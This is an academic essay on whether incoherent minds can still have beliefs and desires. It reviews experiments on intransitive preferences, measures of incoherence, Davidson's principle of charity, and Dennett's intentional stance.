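The students compared only two partners at a time, on different occasions, and could not say that they were indifferent. Seventeen of the 62 chose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. May proposed that they picked whoever was better in two of the three respects. X is more intelligent and richer than Y, Y is more intelligent and more beautiful than Z, and Z is more beautiful and richer than X.

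May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences "even to an approximation". This seems too strong, since 45 of the students chose transitively in an experiment that made cycles easy. Some critics said the other 17 chose in cycles because they had no way to express indifference. But even if all 17 really had cyclic preferences, it would be odd to say that they had no desires. If May's explanation is right, they wanted intelligence, beauty and wealth in a partner, and these desires explain every choice they made, even though they had no overall ranking of the three partners.

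Arnold Rose, a sociologist, published a larger test in 1957. He showed 74 students every possible pair of 13 crimes and asked which crime in each pair was more serious. Two months later he repeated the experiment with the same students. According to Moscati, Rose found 341 cycles the first time and 336 the second, and only three students produced none. Since 13 crimes form 286 groups of three, the 74 students had over 21,000 opportunities each time to produce a cycle of three, and they produced one in fewer than 2% of cases. If they had chosen by tossing a coin, the figure would have been about 25%.

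More than 90% of the cycles from the first round did not recur in the second, and the rest involved crimes that the students had ranked close together. Rose concluded that the students had been careless, or had chosen at random between crimes they considered equally serious. He also judged that truly intransitive preferences are very rare, which may go too far, since people can have a cyclic preference and later lose it. But his figures do suggest that people normally show occasional rather than pervasive intransitivity.

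### One ranking or several?

Amos Tversky's influential 1969 experiment on intransitivity used five gambles in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. In a later version with updated prizes, the riskiest gamble offered a 7 in 24 chance of $28 and the safest an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Neighbouring gambles differed by only $1.40 in the prize and 1 in 24 in the chance of winning. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will choose the larger prize between any two neighbouring gambles. But the difference in probability between the riskiest and safest gambles is too big to ignore, so the same person may choose the safest over the riskiest, completing a cycle.

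In Tversky's experiment, eight students chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. Tversky took a student to prefer whichever gamble they chose more often, and concluded that people could have intransitive preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that this method can make transitive preferences look intransitive. They imagine an academic who always meets her student at the place nearest to where she has just taught. Her rankings of the alumni centre (A), the library (B) and the coffee shop (C) are ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Over a term she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her majority choices therefore form a cycle, even though her ranking on any given day is transitive.

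Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a mixture model, on which a person has a transitive ranking without ties at the moment of each choice, but the ranking may differ from one choice to the next. The probability of choosing x over y, written P(xy), is the total probability of all the rankings that place x above y. Any ranking that fails to place x above z must also fail to place x above y or fail to place y above z. The first failure therefore cannot be more probable than the other two added together:

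1 − P(xz) ≤ (1 − P(xy)) + (1 − P(yz))

Rearranging this gives the triangle inequality, which must hold for every three different options:

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

The academic passes, since ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ is exactly 1. Suppose a colleague chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. Her majority choices are transitive, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce these percentages. For a mixture to fit the first two, she would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

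If a person chooses one option from each pair in a set of five, there are 20 distinct inequalities, two for each of the ten groups of three. A set of choice probabilities fits the model if and only if it satisfies all 20. But an experimenter sees only how often the person chose each option, and these frequencies may break an inequality by chance. The test therefore finds the probabilities permitted by the model that make the person's choices most likely, and measures how much worse they fit than the observed frequencies do. It rejects the model if a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The calculation assumes that each choice is independent of the others.

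Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one inequality, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. Tversky had picked these eight from a group of 18 because they seemed prone to intransitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, 36 satisfied every inequality and only two violated the model significantly, both from the same student. The test was fairly sensitive, rejecting the model in 76.6% of 1,000 simulations that used choice probabilities the model does not allow.

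People can pass this test even if their choices are very disordered. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice chooses each option half the time and passes easily, since ½ + ½ − ½ is well below 1. Someone who has one cyclic set of preferences half the time and the reverse cycle the other half also passes, although this person's preferences are never transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts their approach with an alternative that allows for people mistakenly choosing the option they don't prefer.

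Other researchers have looked for cycles that a mixture of rankings could not explain. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used lotteries inspired by a mathematical paradox, which we can illustrate with three lotteries that each have three equally likely prizes:

- Lottery A pays £2, £4 or £9.
- Lottery B pays £1, £6 or £8.
- Lottery C pays £3, £5 or £7.

Lotteries A, B and C each have an average prize of £5. But A pays more than B in five of the nine combinations of prizes, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Someone who always takes the lottery more likely to pay the larger amount will therefore have cyclic preferences, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna considered whether variable but transitive preferences could explain the cycles in their experiment, and concluded that some of the cycles were genuine.

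However, the evidence favours transitivity when people choose between potential romantic partners. In an experiment reported in *Transitive Mate Preferences*, people repeatedly chose one of two potential partners. Four models with transitive preferences explained the choices better overall than four that allowed intransitive ones. Intransitive preferences probably exist, but they seem to be less common than Tversky's readers came to believe.

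The mixture model keeps preferences transitive at each moment by letting them change over time. This is reasonable for the academic, whose rankings depend on where she has been teaching. If her ranking changed at every choice and nothing about her situation explained the changes, her choices would still satisfy every triangle inequality. But saying that she preferred the library at a particular moment would not help us explain or predict anything else she did.

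### Jays, bees and starlings

Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment with twelve gray jays in Ontario. Each jay had to hop into one of two wire tubes to collect raisins, which it then carried off and stored. Each tube held one raisin at a depth of 28 cm, two at 42 cm or three at 56 cm, and going deeper presumably felt more dangerous. Each jay chose between each pair of options 50 times. All twelve chose one raisin over two, and two over three, in more than half of the trials. None showed a clear preference for one raisin over three.

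One jay chose one raisin over two in 76% of trials, two over three in 80%, and one over three in only 36%. This violates the triangle inequality, because 0.76 + 0.80 − 0.36 = 1.20, which is above the limit of 1. Regenwetter and colleagues found significant violations in four of the twelve birds. The jays may have been doing something like what Tversky's students did, treating one extra raisin as not worth the extra danger but two extra raisins as sometimes worth it.

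If desire required transitivity, we might have to say that these four jays had no desires while the other eight did, although all twelve were doing much the same thing. It seems better to say that they all wanted raisins and wanted to avoid danger, but that they had no consistent way of trading one off against the other.

Animals also violate other axioms. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should not come to prefer coffee after learning that cocoa is also available. Shafir, Waite and Smith found in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* that adding a third option changed the animals' preference between the first two. Bateson and colleagues (2002) noted that the few existing tests of rationality in animals had all found irrational behaviour.

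Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, offer a different explanation based on work with starlings. The options an animal is given affect how much it eats, and a hungry bird may reasonably choose differently from a full one. A bird that seems inconsistent may therefore have consistent preferences within each state. Hunger is a less likely explanation for the jays in Ontario, because they were storing the raisins and did the three tests in different orders.

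### Measuring partial coherence

Counting violations is a poor way to measure how incoherent someone is. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a person comparing the numbers from 0 to 101 prefers larger numbers to smaller ones, with a single exception. Preferring 0 to 2 would create one cycle, while preferring 0 to 101 would create 100, one for each number in between. In both cases, reversing that one preference would make the person's preferences transitive.

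In the 1970s, the economist Sydney Afriat proposed a measure for choices made on a budget. Suppose apples cost £1 a kilo and pears £2, and a shopper spends £10 on 2 kilos of apples and 4 of pears. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends £10 on 4 kilos of apples and 2 of pears. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for £8. If she prefers more fruit to less, each choice suggests that she prefers the basket she bought that week to the other one.

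We can remove the contradiction by shrinking her budget in our calculations. If she had less than £8 a week, she could not have afforded the basket she turned down, so her choices in the two weeks would no longer conflict. Afriat's index is the largest fraction of the budget at which the contradictions disappear, which here is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper has an index of 1. Someone who bought 3 kilos of apples and 3.5 of pears the first week, and 3.5 of apples and 3 of pears the second, would contradict herself in the same way, but her rejected baskets would have cost £9.50, so her index would be 0.95.

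Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman used this index in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). They asked 1,182 Dutch adults to divide each of 25 budgets between two investments, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to do so. The average index was about 0.88, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. People with higher incomes and more education tended to be more consistent, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth.

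Choices can score high without making much sense. A shopper who spends all her money on whichever fruit comes first in the alphabet gets a perfect score of 1. Scores also depend on the budgets. If each budget lets a shopper buy everything the previous one did and more, no two choices that use up the whole budget can contradict each other, so even a shopper who spends it all on a random basket each time scores 1. An index of 0.88 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which budgets people faced.

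Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed measuring the incoherence of a person's credences by the loss a Dutch book can guarantee, and Julia Staffel has developed the idea in her work on degrees of rationality. The loss has to be measured relative to the stakes, because otherwise making every bet ten times as large would make the same credences look ten times as incoherent.

Suppose a student has credence 0.3 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.5 that she is a feminist bank teller. The student will pay 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and will accept 30 cents for promising to pay someone $1 if Linda is a bank teller. This leaves the student 20 cents down. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the two $1 payments cancel out. If she is not a bank teller, neither bet pays. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, the student loses another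 dollar. The student is sure to lose at least 20 cents on total stakes of $2, which gives an incoherence score of 0.1. A student whose credences were 0.3 and 0.31 would score only 0.005.

One way to allow for the stakes is to divide the guaranteed loss by the total stakes, and another is to divide it by the largest single stake. Suppose one person has credence 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation, and another makes this mistake about ten unrelated statements. Dividing by the total stakes gives both people a score of 0.01, because the second person's losses and stakes are both ten times as large. Dividing by the largest stake gives the first person 0.02 and the second 0.2. Dividing by the total is useful for finding out how serious someone's worst incoherence is, while dividing by the largest stake also reflects how widespread it is. A theory that requires believers to be coherent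 "by and large" would presumably need something closer to the latter.

### What the experiments rule out

These findings rule out the strictest requirements. If having credences required obeying the axioms of probability perfectly, many of the students who read about Linda would have had no credences. If having desires required perfectly transitive preferences, nearly all of Rose's students would have had no desires. Weaker requirements are harder to rule out, partly because many of the experiments were designed to produce mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman chose descriptions to make the wrong answer attractive, and Tversky chose students who seemed likely to be intransitive. The same people may be far more coherent when deciding what to have for lunch or how to get home.

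We also cannot learn from the experiments how incoherent someone could become before they stopped having beliefs and desires, because everyone who took part presumably had both. If one of the Dutch participants had scored 0.4, Choi and colleagues would have had no reason to conclude that he had no desires. He might have been bored or misunderstood the instructions. Testing people whose minds are more disordered, such as some people with severe delusions, would not solve the problem by itself, because we would still need to know which of them had beliefs.

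The experimenters had to assume that the students had some beliefs and desires. An answer about Linda counted as a mistake only if the student understood what a bank teller is, accepted the description of Linda and wanted to answer the question. A student who did none of these things and ticked a box at random might have given the same answer, but it would not have been an incoherent judgement about Linda.

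## Why does Davidson tie belief to rationality?

Donald Davidson thought that every mistake, like the students' mistakes about Linda, depends on a background of rational beliefs. In essays from the 1970s and 1980s, he argued that people can be irrational only because they are mostly rational, and that a creature whose attitudes were incoherent throughout would have no attitudes.

### Working out beliefs and meanings together

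In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson's interpreter must learn to understand a man named Kurt, who says "Es regnet". She can see that it is raining and can tell that Kurt holds his sentence true, but she doesn't know what it means. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, she can't find out what the sentence means without knowing what Kurt believes, or what he believes without knowing what the sentence means.

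Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet" again the next day, under a clear sky. He might mean that it is raining, having mistaken a garden sprinkler for rain, or he might mean that water is falling, and be right. The sentence could even mean that the moon is made of cheese, if Kurt has odd enough beliefs about the moon. We can make any translation fit what he says by adjusting the beliefs we attribute to him.

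In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), Davidson compared this problem to the one Ramsey solved for credence and utility. Mina's choices depended on both, and we could separate them only by starting with a coin that she thought equally likely to land either way. Davidson starts by assuming that Kurt's beliefs are mostly true and consistent. If Kurt and his neighbours usually hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby and not otherwise, the interpreter can conclude that the sentence means that it is raining, and attribute the occasional exception to error.

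This assumption is the principle of charity. Neil Wilson named it in the late 1950s while discussing how to tell whom a name refers to. He imagines a speaker, Charles, who says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to a certain Latin construction, and was married to Boadicea. But Boadicea's husband was Prasutagus. If Charles meant Prasutagus by "Caesar", he would be right about the marriage and wrong about nearly everything else, so we take him to mean Julius Caesar and to be wrong about the marriage.

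W. V. Quine applied the principle to logic in *Word and Object* (1960), in discussing how a linguist could translate the language of a people nobody had ever communicated with. O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, quotes Quine's remark that when an English speaker answers a question with "Yes and no", we don't suppose she is affirming and denying the same thing. If the question was whether a film was good, we assume she means it was good in some ways and bad in others. Quine's reason was that, beyond a certain point, silliness in a speaker is less likely than bad translation. Davidson adopted this policy. His interpreter first fits her own logic onto the new language as a whole, and only then matches sentences to the circumstances in which people hold them true.

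Quine's reason concerns likelihood, so a speaker might really be that silly. A detective may have to assume that most witnesses are honest to get anywhere, but that doesn't make them honest. Davidson wanted the stronger conclusion that a thoroughly incoherent believer is impossible, and charity as a method of interpretation does not establish this by itself. Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, separates the argument that interpretation requires rationality from an argument that starts directly from the nature of thought. Davidson used both. The second doesn't depend on interpreters, but the first supports his stronger conclusion only if, as he held, a fully informed interpreter could discover everything a person believes.

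### The argument from content

The second argument appears most clearly in *Incoherence and Irrationality* (1985), which Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, reprinted. We can set it out in five steps:

1. A belief has the content it has partly because of its relations to the believer's other beliefs and desires.
2. Many of these relations are rational ones. The belief that it is about to rain tends to make people who want to stay dry take an umbrella. Someone who has this belief, and also believes that if it rains it pours, will normally believe that it is about to pour.
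3. If too many of these relations are missing, nothing makes a state the belief that it is about to rain, as opposed to some other belief or no belief at all.
4. Two beliefs contradict each other only if each has a definite content.
5. A creature's beliefs therefore cannot be incoherent throughout, because that much incoherence would remove the contents that were supposed to conflict.

Another of Davidson's examples is the thought that a piece of ice is melting. Suppose a woman says "the ice is melting", but denies that ice is cold or solid, that it has anything to do with water, and that melting changes it. We would have no good reason to say that she was expressing any beliefs about ice, even absurd ones. She might be using the word "ice" for something else, or repeating a sentence that she doesn't understand.

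One might accept that a belief's content depends on its relations to other beliefs but doubt that those relations have to be rational. O'Brien considers a community whose water contains a drug that affects their reasoning. Whenever they believe one thing, and believe that it entails a second, they conclude that the second is false. So described, they are consistently irrational, but an interpreter can explain their inferences more simply by supposing that the word she translated as "entails" means "rules out", which makes their reasoning valid. Regular departures from logic tend to disappear in this way, because the inferences people draw with a word are much of our evidence for what they mean by it. This is a good reason to accept the second step for words like "if" and "not", though it is less clear that the reason extends to words like "ice".

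In *Psychology as Philosophy* (1974), Davidson compared rationality to the conditions for measuring length. If one rod seemed longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would conclude that we had failed to measure length or that the rods had changed, not that their lengths were circular. Davidson thought that consistency similarly determines where we can apply the concepts of belief and desire. But the comparison can mislead, because a single cycle would stop us assigning lengths to the rods, and Davidson did not think that a single cycle in someone's preferences would show that they had no desires.

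### How much rationality?

Davidson's requirement applies to a person's attitudes taken together. He held that no belief is irrational in itself, however strange it seems to others, and that a belief is irrational only if it conflicts with something else the person accepts. For example, it is irrational to believe that your lottery ticket will win if you also believe that it has one chance in a million, but the belief might be reasonable if you have inside information.

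Davidson did not specify how much conflict a mind can contain. "It is a matter of degree", he wrote, and he thought we cannot settle in advance which departures from rationality we will be able to understand. Small errors are easy to identify because we agree with so much else the person believes. As the errors multiply, it becomes harder to say what any of the person's attitudes are, including the ones that seemed sensible.

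Davidson illustrated this with a mistake of his own. Coming home from work in Princeton one warm afternoon, he walked into the house next door, thinking it was his. He found his neighbour's wife there and was slightly startled when she offered him a drink. He thought that someone had rearranged the furniture and that much of it was new. He realised his mistake only when he saw that the whole room was a mirror image of his own living room. He had kept inventing explanations for each new oddity long after he should have considered another hypothesis, which violated his own standards for weighing evidence. But his explanations make sense as attempts to preserve the false assumption that he was at home. We can follow them because we know that he wanted to go home, recognised his neighbour, and remembered where the fireplace ought to be.

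Davidson named several principles that no believer could wholly lack:

- the basic principles of logic
- the principle of total evidence, which tells us to accept the hypothesis that all our evidence supports
- the principle of continence, which tells us to act on our judgement of what is best, all things considered
- the basic principles of decision theory, including transitivity

A person doesn't have to be able to state these principles, and nobody decides to adopt them. Davidson regretted saying that people "subscribe" to them, since he meant only that a creature with attitudes must mostly think and act in accordance with them. Anyone can act against their better judgement sometimes, as he admitted doing when he stayed up late arguing about politics, but he thought nobody could do so as a rule. He also denied there was a definite list of such principles.

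Davidson illustrates transitivity with a choice between a large house that rents for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 and a small one for $600. You prefer the large house to the medium one and the medium to the small, because the difference in rent is fairly small each time. But you prefer the small house to the large one, because $400 more is too much. Davidson imagines telling you that this is irrational, and you replying that those are his standards and not yours. He concludes that he should not have started this argument, because he thinks that if you have preferences at all, you already conform to transitivity for the most part. Your circular preferences are then a lapse by your own standards. This would explain why May's students could have desires despite their circular choices, but it does not show that transitivity belongs on the list, since we could understand their choices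 without it.

Davidson held that nobody can believe an obvious contradiction while recognising it as one. If a man tells us "I am bald and I am not bald", we should look for another interpretation of his words. But he can believe that he is bald and also believe that he is not bald, provided he never puts the two beliefs together. Davidson explained how such beliefs could coexist by dividing the mind into overlapping parts.

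### The dog and the oak tree

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson denied that dogs have beliefs, because he thought that only creatures with language have them. He discussed Norman Malcolm's story about a dog chasing a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment, the cat swerves and climbs a maple instead, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. It seems natural to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak, which Davidson's view rules out.

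One of Davidson's arguments extends the argument from content. To believe that the cat is in a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, that they need soil and water, and that they burn. No particular belief about trees is required, but unless the dog has many such beliefs, we have no reason to say that it is thinking of the oak as a tree. His other argument is that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. A believer must understand that beliefs can be mistaken, and he thought that creatures could acquire the idea of an objective truth, which their beliefs might fail to match, only by communicating with one another.

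The main reply, which John Searle made in *Animal Minds* (1994), is that a creature can correct a mistake without having the concept of a mistake. If the dog sees the cat run across the next garden, it will stop barking at the oak and give chase. It has changed its mind because of what it saw, and it didn't need to think "my belief was false". This reply seems right, and it leaves the argument from content intact. The dog may have no beliefs about trees as such, but it could have simpler ones about where the cat is and how to reach it, related to each other well enough to guide its chase. On this view, whether the gray jays have beliefs depends on whether their attitudes to raisins and danger are connected in enough ways, whereas Davidson would deny beliefs even to a perfectly consistent jay.

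### Gullible

O'Brien's main counterexample is an imaginary city called Gullible, whose inhabitants believe whatever anyone tells them. They regard trust as the highest virtue and expel people who doubt another person's word. Visitors used to tell them the truth, but tourists have recently started telling them falsehoods for fun. The Gulliblians have discovered that the world is round and heard from tourists that it is flat, and they believe both. They say they expect no rain but take their raincoats. They argue passionately that meat is murder, then eat steak tartare with the tourists. At any one time they are aware of at most one belief in each contradictory pair, though they sometimes wonder whether to put up holly, because they believe both that it is Christmas and that it isn't.

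O'Brien argues that an interpreter who assumed the Gulliblians were mostly consistent would make no progress with them. We understand them anyway, because we know about their moral code and can imagine thinking as they do. He also denies that they would have to resolve any contradictions they discovered. They might instead develop ways of never noticing the contradictions.

Some of O'Brien's evidence is weaker than he suggests. A man who thinks there is a 20% chance of rain can say that he doesn't expect any and still sensibly take a raincoat. People often eat meat while believing that it is wrong. But we can grant that the Gulliblians hold both beliefs in each pair, since he describes their upbringing and behaviour in enough detail to make this plausible.

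Davidson's best defence is that O'Brien's description relies on a great deal of coherence. When the Gulliblian argues against eating meat, we assume he knows what meat is and that animals die to provide it. When he orders the steak, we assume he can recognise steak, knows what waiters do, and wants his dinner. Suppose the tourists had also persuaded him that steak is a kind of hat, that waiters are furniture and that animals are numbers, and that he drew on these beliefs as often as on their opposites, in no discernible pattern. Then what he said and ordered would not be evidence of any particular belief or desire about meat.

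O'Brien could reply that the Gulliblian has two orderly sets of beliefs, one for debates and another for restaurants, and that each belief fits with the others in its set. In principle, every belief in one set could have its opposite in the other. This would refute Davidson's claim if the claim meant that most of a person's beliefs must have no opposite anywhere in that person's mind. But the argument from content requires only that each belief have enough other beliefs that fit with it, and the Gulliblian's beliefs do. O'Brien accepts that a person's beliefs must be logically related in some way, and denies only that any fixed set of relations is necessary. Davidson largely agreed, saying that there was no definite list of principles.

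### Are the principles needed at all?

In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore question whether attributing beliefs involves any assumption about what a creature ought to believe. They are mainly criticising Dennett, but two of their arguments would also damage Davidson's position. In the first, they grant for the sake of argument that we would not call a state a "belief" unless it belonged to a mostly true and coherent set. A creature could still have "shmeliefs", which work just like beliefs and are true or false in the same circumstances but don't have to be mostly true or coherent. It is hard to see why we should care if our own states turned out to be shmeliefs.

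This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the definition of "belief", but Davidson's argument also applies to shmeliefs. A shmelief that it is raining has to be about rain, and according to Davidson no state is about rain unless it has enough rational relations to other states. Fodor and Lepore say their opponent needs an argument that nothing can have content without satisfying the principles of charity, and Davidson tried to provide one. They can resist it by rejecting the first step. Perhaps a state is about rain simply because rain causes it in the right way, whatever else is in the person's mind. Davidson agreed that causes in the world help determine what beliefs are about, so the disagreement is over whether causes alone could do so.

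Their second argument is that we can often predict what people will think or do without assuming that they are rational. We know that the Moon will look larger to our friends when it is near the horizon, although nobody is sure why. Some chess players reliably fall for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, and we can exploit this weakness without knowing what is wrong with their planning. We need only a reliable connection between mental states, or between a mental state and behaviour, whether or not the connection is rational.

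The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains that Davidson denied there could be strict laws connecting mental states with each other. Fodor and Lepore reply that he assumed charity in arguing for this, so he cannot use it to defend charity, and that they need only laws that hold other things being equal. They are right on both points, but the chess player is still a problem for them. To fall for a fork, he must know how knights move, recognise the pieces, and want to win. Someone who moved pieces at random might lose his queen in the same way without having fallen for anything. Fodor and Lepore anticipate the suggestion that their predictions work only against a background of rationality, and object that nobody has yet shown why. The argument from content is meant to show why, so the dispute again depends on that argument's first step.

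### People like us

In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), Richard Grandy proposed replacing charity with a principle of humanity. An interpreter should assume that the relations among a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings are as similar as possible to her own, which means attributing the errors she would have made in that person's place. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The only man he can see with a martini glass is drinking water from it and is not a philosopher. A philosopher in the garden, whom Paul can't see, is drinking the only martini at the party. It is much more plausible that Paul has made an understandable mistake about the man in front of him than that he is talking about the man in the garden. If we simply tried to make his beliefs true, we would have to interpret him as talking about the man in the garden.

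The principle also handles some kinds of incoherence better. An interpreter determined to treat the students who read about Linda as consistent would have to assume that they meant "plausible" by "probable", whatever the rest of the evidence suggested. An interpreter who follows Grandy can notice that the wrong answer tempts her too, and conclude that many of the students made a real mistake.

Davidson could accept much of this. He wrote that an interpreter must begin by assuming that the other person is much like herself and then adjust as evidence accumulates, and he never thought that the best interpretation was the one with the fewest errors. But similarity to us cannot replace coherence as a condition for having beliefs. Fodor and Lepore describe a three-year-old who hears an adult talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction in philosophy. The child thinks, correctly, that the adult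 has beliefs that the child can't understand or express. If having a belief consisted in being in a state like one the interpreter could be in, the child's thought would make no sense. Similarly, a Martian who never made mistakes about probability would be less like us than the students were, but we would have no reason to doubt that it had beliefs. Grandy's principle is a better guide than charity to which mistakes we should attribute, while the argument from content explains why there must be a limit to them.

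### Back to Nassau Street

On Davidson's view, Lewis clearly had his three beliefs about Princeton. We can assume that he knew what streets and railways were and could tell north from east, so he had plenty of other beliefs that gave each of the three its content. He also never believed their conjunction, and when he put them together, he gave two of them up because the three conflicted by his own standards.

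Davidson's view gives a less definite answer about the imagined Lewis, who is muddled about every street. No particular number of muddled streets is the limit, but as the number grew, we would eventually have no more reason to say that he believed both that Nassau Street ran east-west and that it ran north-south than to say that he had no view about it. He would lose his beliefs about the directions of streets first. Whether he would also lose his beliefs about logic or lunch depends on how much the content of one belief depends on beliefs about distant subjects. Davidson thought that attributing any one belief presupposes "endlessly more", but he did not say how quickly the importance of these other beliefs declines as their subjects become more remote.

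## When is imperfect behaviour still best explained by beliefs and desires?

Davidson gave no measure of how much disorder a mind can contain. Other interpretationists have looked for one by asking how well beliefs and desires explain what a subject does. On this approach, someone can break the axioms of decision theory and often reason badly, and still have beliefs and desires, as long as attributing them explains their behaviour better than the alternatives do.

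### The intentional stance

Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. They assume that it will work as its makers intended. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) calls this the design stance. To predict what the clock would do when full of liquid helium, we would have to take the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics. With people, and with some animals and machines, we can instead take the intentional stance and predict that they will do what is rational given the beliefs and desires they ought to have.

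The interpreter starts by assuming that the subject believes every truth that matters to his interests and that his experience has put within reach. She attributes a false belief only if she can explain how he came to hold it, and most of the other beliefs in that explanation will be true. For example, a man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool also has the true beliefs that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. The interpreter likewise starts by assuming that the subject is fully rational, so that he believes everything that follows from his beliefs and never contradicts himself, and she lowers her expectations as the evidence requires.

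Dennett defines believing something as being disposed to behave in the ways that would be rational given one's other beliefs and desires. This looks circular because it defines each belief in terms of others. In a passage quoted in Klempner's *A Defense of Intentional Realism* (1997), Dennett compares this to valence in chemistry. We can't say what valence an element has without mentioning the valences of other elements, but the whole set of valences yields predictions that chemists can test.

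Dennett also considers the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with these attitudes would stay put, and so does the lectern. Its behaviour is perfectly coherent, but Dennett denies that this makes it a believer. We already knew it would not move, and we chose its beliefs and desires to match, so attributing them doesn't help us predict anything new.

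The intentional stance helps us a great deal in predicting people's behaviour, even when we can't use it to work out exactly what they will do. A chess player typically has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable. An interpreter who can't tell which of these the player will choose can still rule out most of the legal moves. Dennett accepts that the stance works imperfectly because nobody is perfectly rational. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, he thinks there may be no fact of the matter about exactly which beliefs they have.

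### Patterns with exceptions

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes the idea of imperfect success more precise using six frames, each with ten rows of 90 dots. In every row, runs of ten black dots alternated with runs of ten white ones to form five black bars, but random noise changed some of the dots. The bars were obvious in the frame where noise affected about 1% of the dots and had disappeared entirely in the one where it affected half.

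Sending someone a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For the frame with 1% noise, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of the exceptions takes far fewer bits. For the frame with 50% noise, listing the exceptions takes as many bits as sending every dot. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing the data point by point, whether or not anyone can find that description. The exceptions make the description longer, but nobody has to explain them.

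We can apply this test to choices, using invented numbers as an illustration. Nadia buys lunch in a canteen 1,000 times, each time choosing between two dishes. Someone who knows which dishes were on offer would need 1,000 bits to list her choices. An interpreter instead attributes a profile to her, a set of beliefs about the dishes and desires about price and taste that predicts one choice each day. The interpreter then has to record only the days on which she departed from the profile. If she departs from it at random with probability p, the best code needs, on average, this many bits per choice:

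p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

If p is 0.05, this is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.286, so recording the departures takes about 286 bits. The interpreter must also state the profile, which we can suppose takes 100 bits.

| Departures | Bits to record them in 1,000 choices | Total with the profile | Choices before the profile pays for itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 286 | 386 | about 140 |
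| 20% | 722 | 822 | about 360 |
| 40% | 971 | 1,071 | about 3,440 |

If Nadia departs from the profile in 5% of her choices, describing them with the profile takes 614 fewer bits than listing them, but if she departs from it in 40%, it takes 71 more. A more complicated profile would need to predict more of her choices to be worth stating.

However, 40% is not a fixed limit. If Nadia kept choosing the same way for 5,000 lunches, the profile would save about 45 bits, and it would be strange if she acquired desires about lunch just by eating more lunches. An interpretationist could avoid this by counting all the choices she is disposed to make, including ones nobody will ever offer her. But then the number of choices has no limit, so the length of the profile hardly matters, and a profile that did even slightly better than chance would pass. Beating a list is therefore a weak requirement, and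 the harder test is whether the profile beats other short descriptions of the same behaviour.

### The most natural fit

Goldstein describes a tempting view, which he traces to Lewis, that a person's credences and utilities are the most natural pair of functions that approximately match the person's betting dispositions. Because the match need only be approximate, someone with a few intransitive preferences can still have credences and utilities if one pair of functions explains almost all their other preferences. On this view, Mina's circular preferences among fruit would not prevent her from believing that Liverpool will probably win.

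The word "natural" rules out profiles that fit well for the wrong reasons. Suppose Nadia has always preferred cheap dishes. A profile on which she wants cheap dishes until next March and expensive ones afterwards fits her choices so far as well as one on which she just wants cheap dishes. A profile with a separate clause for each time she chose something else fits even better. Lewis held that some properties mark real similarities while others are arbitrary groupings. Neither profile relies on real similarities in what Nadia wants.

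This also helps with a difficulty in counting bits, since the length of a description depends on the language. In a language with a single word for "cheap until March and expensive afterwards", the strange profile would take no more words to describe than the ordinary one. Lewis's view gives a reason to prefer a language whose basic words stand for natural properties. Anyone who doubts that some properties are objectively more natural than others must accept that the length of a profile's description partly depends on who is interpreting.

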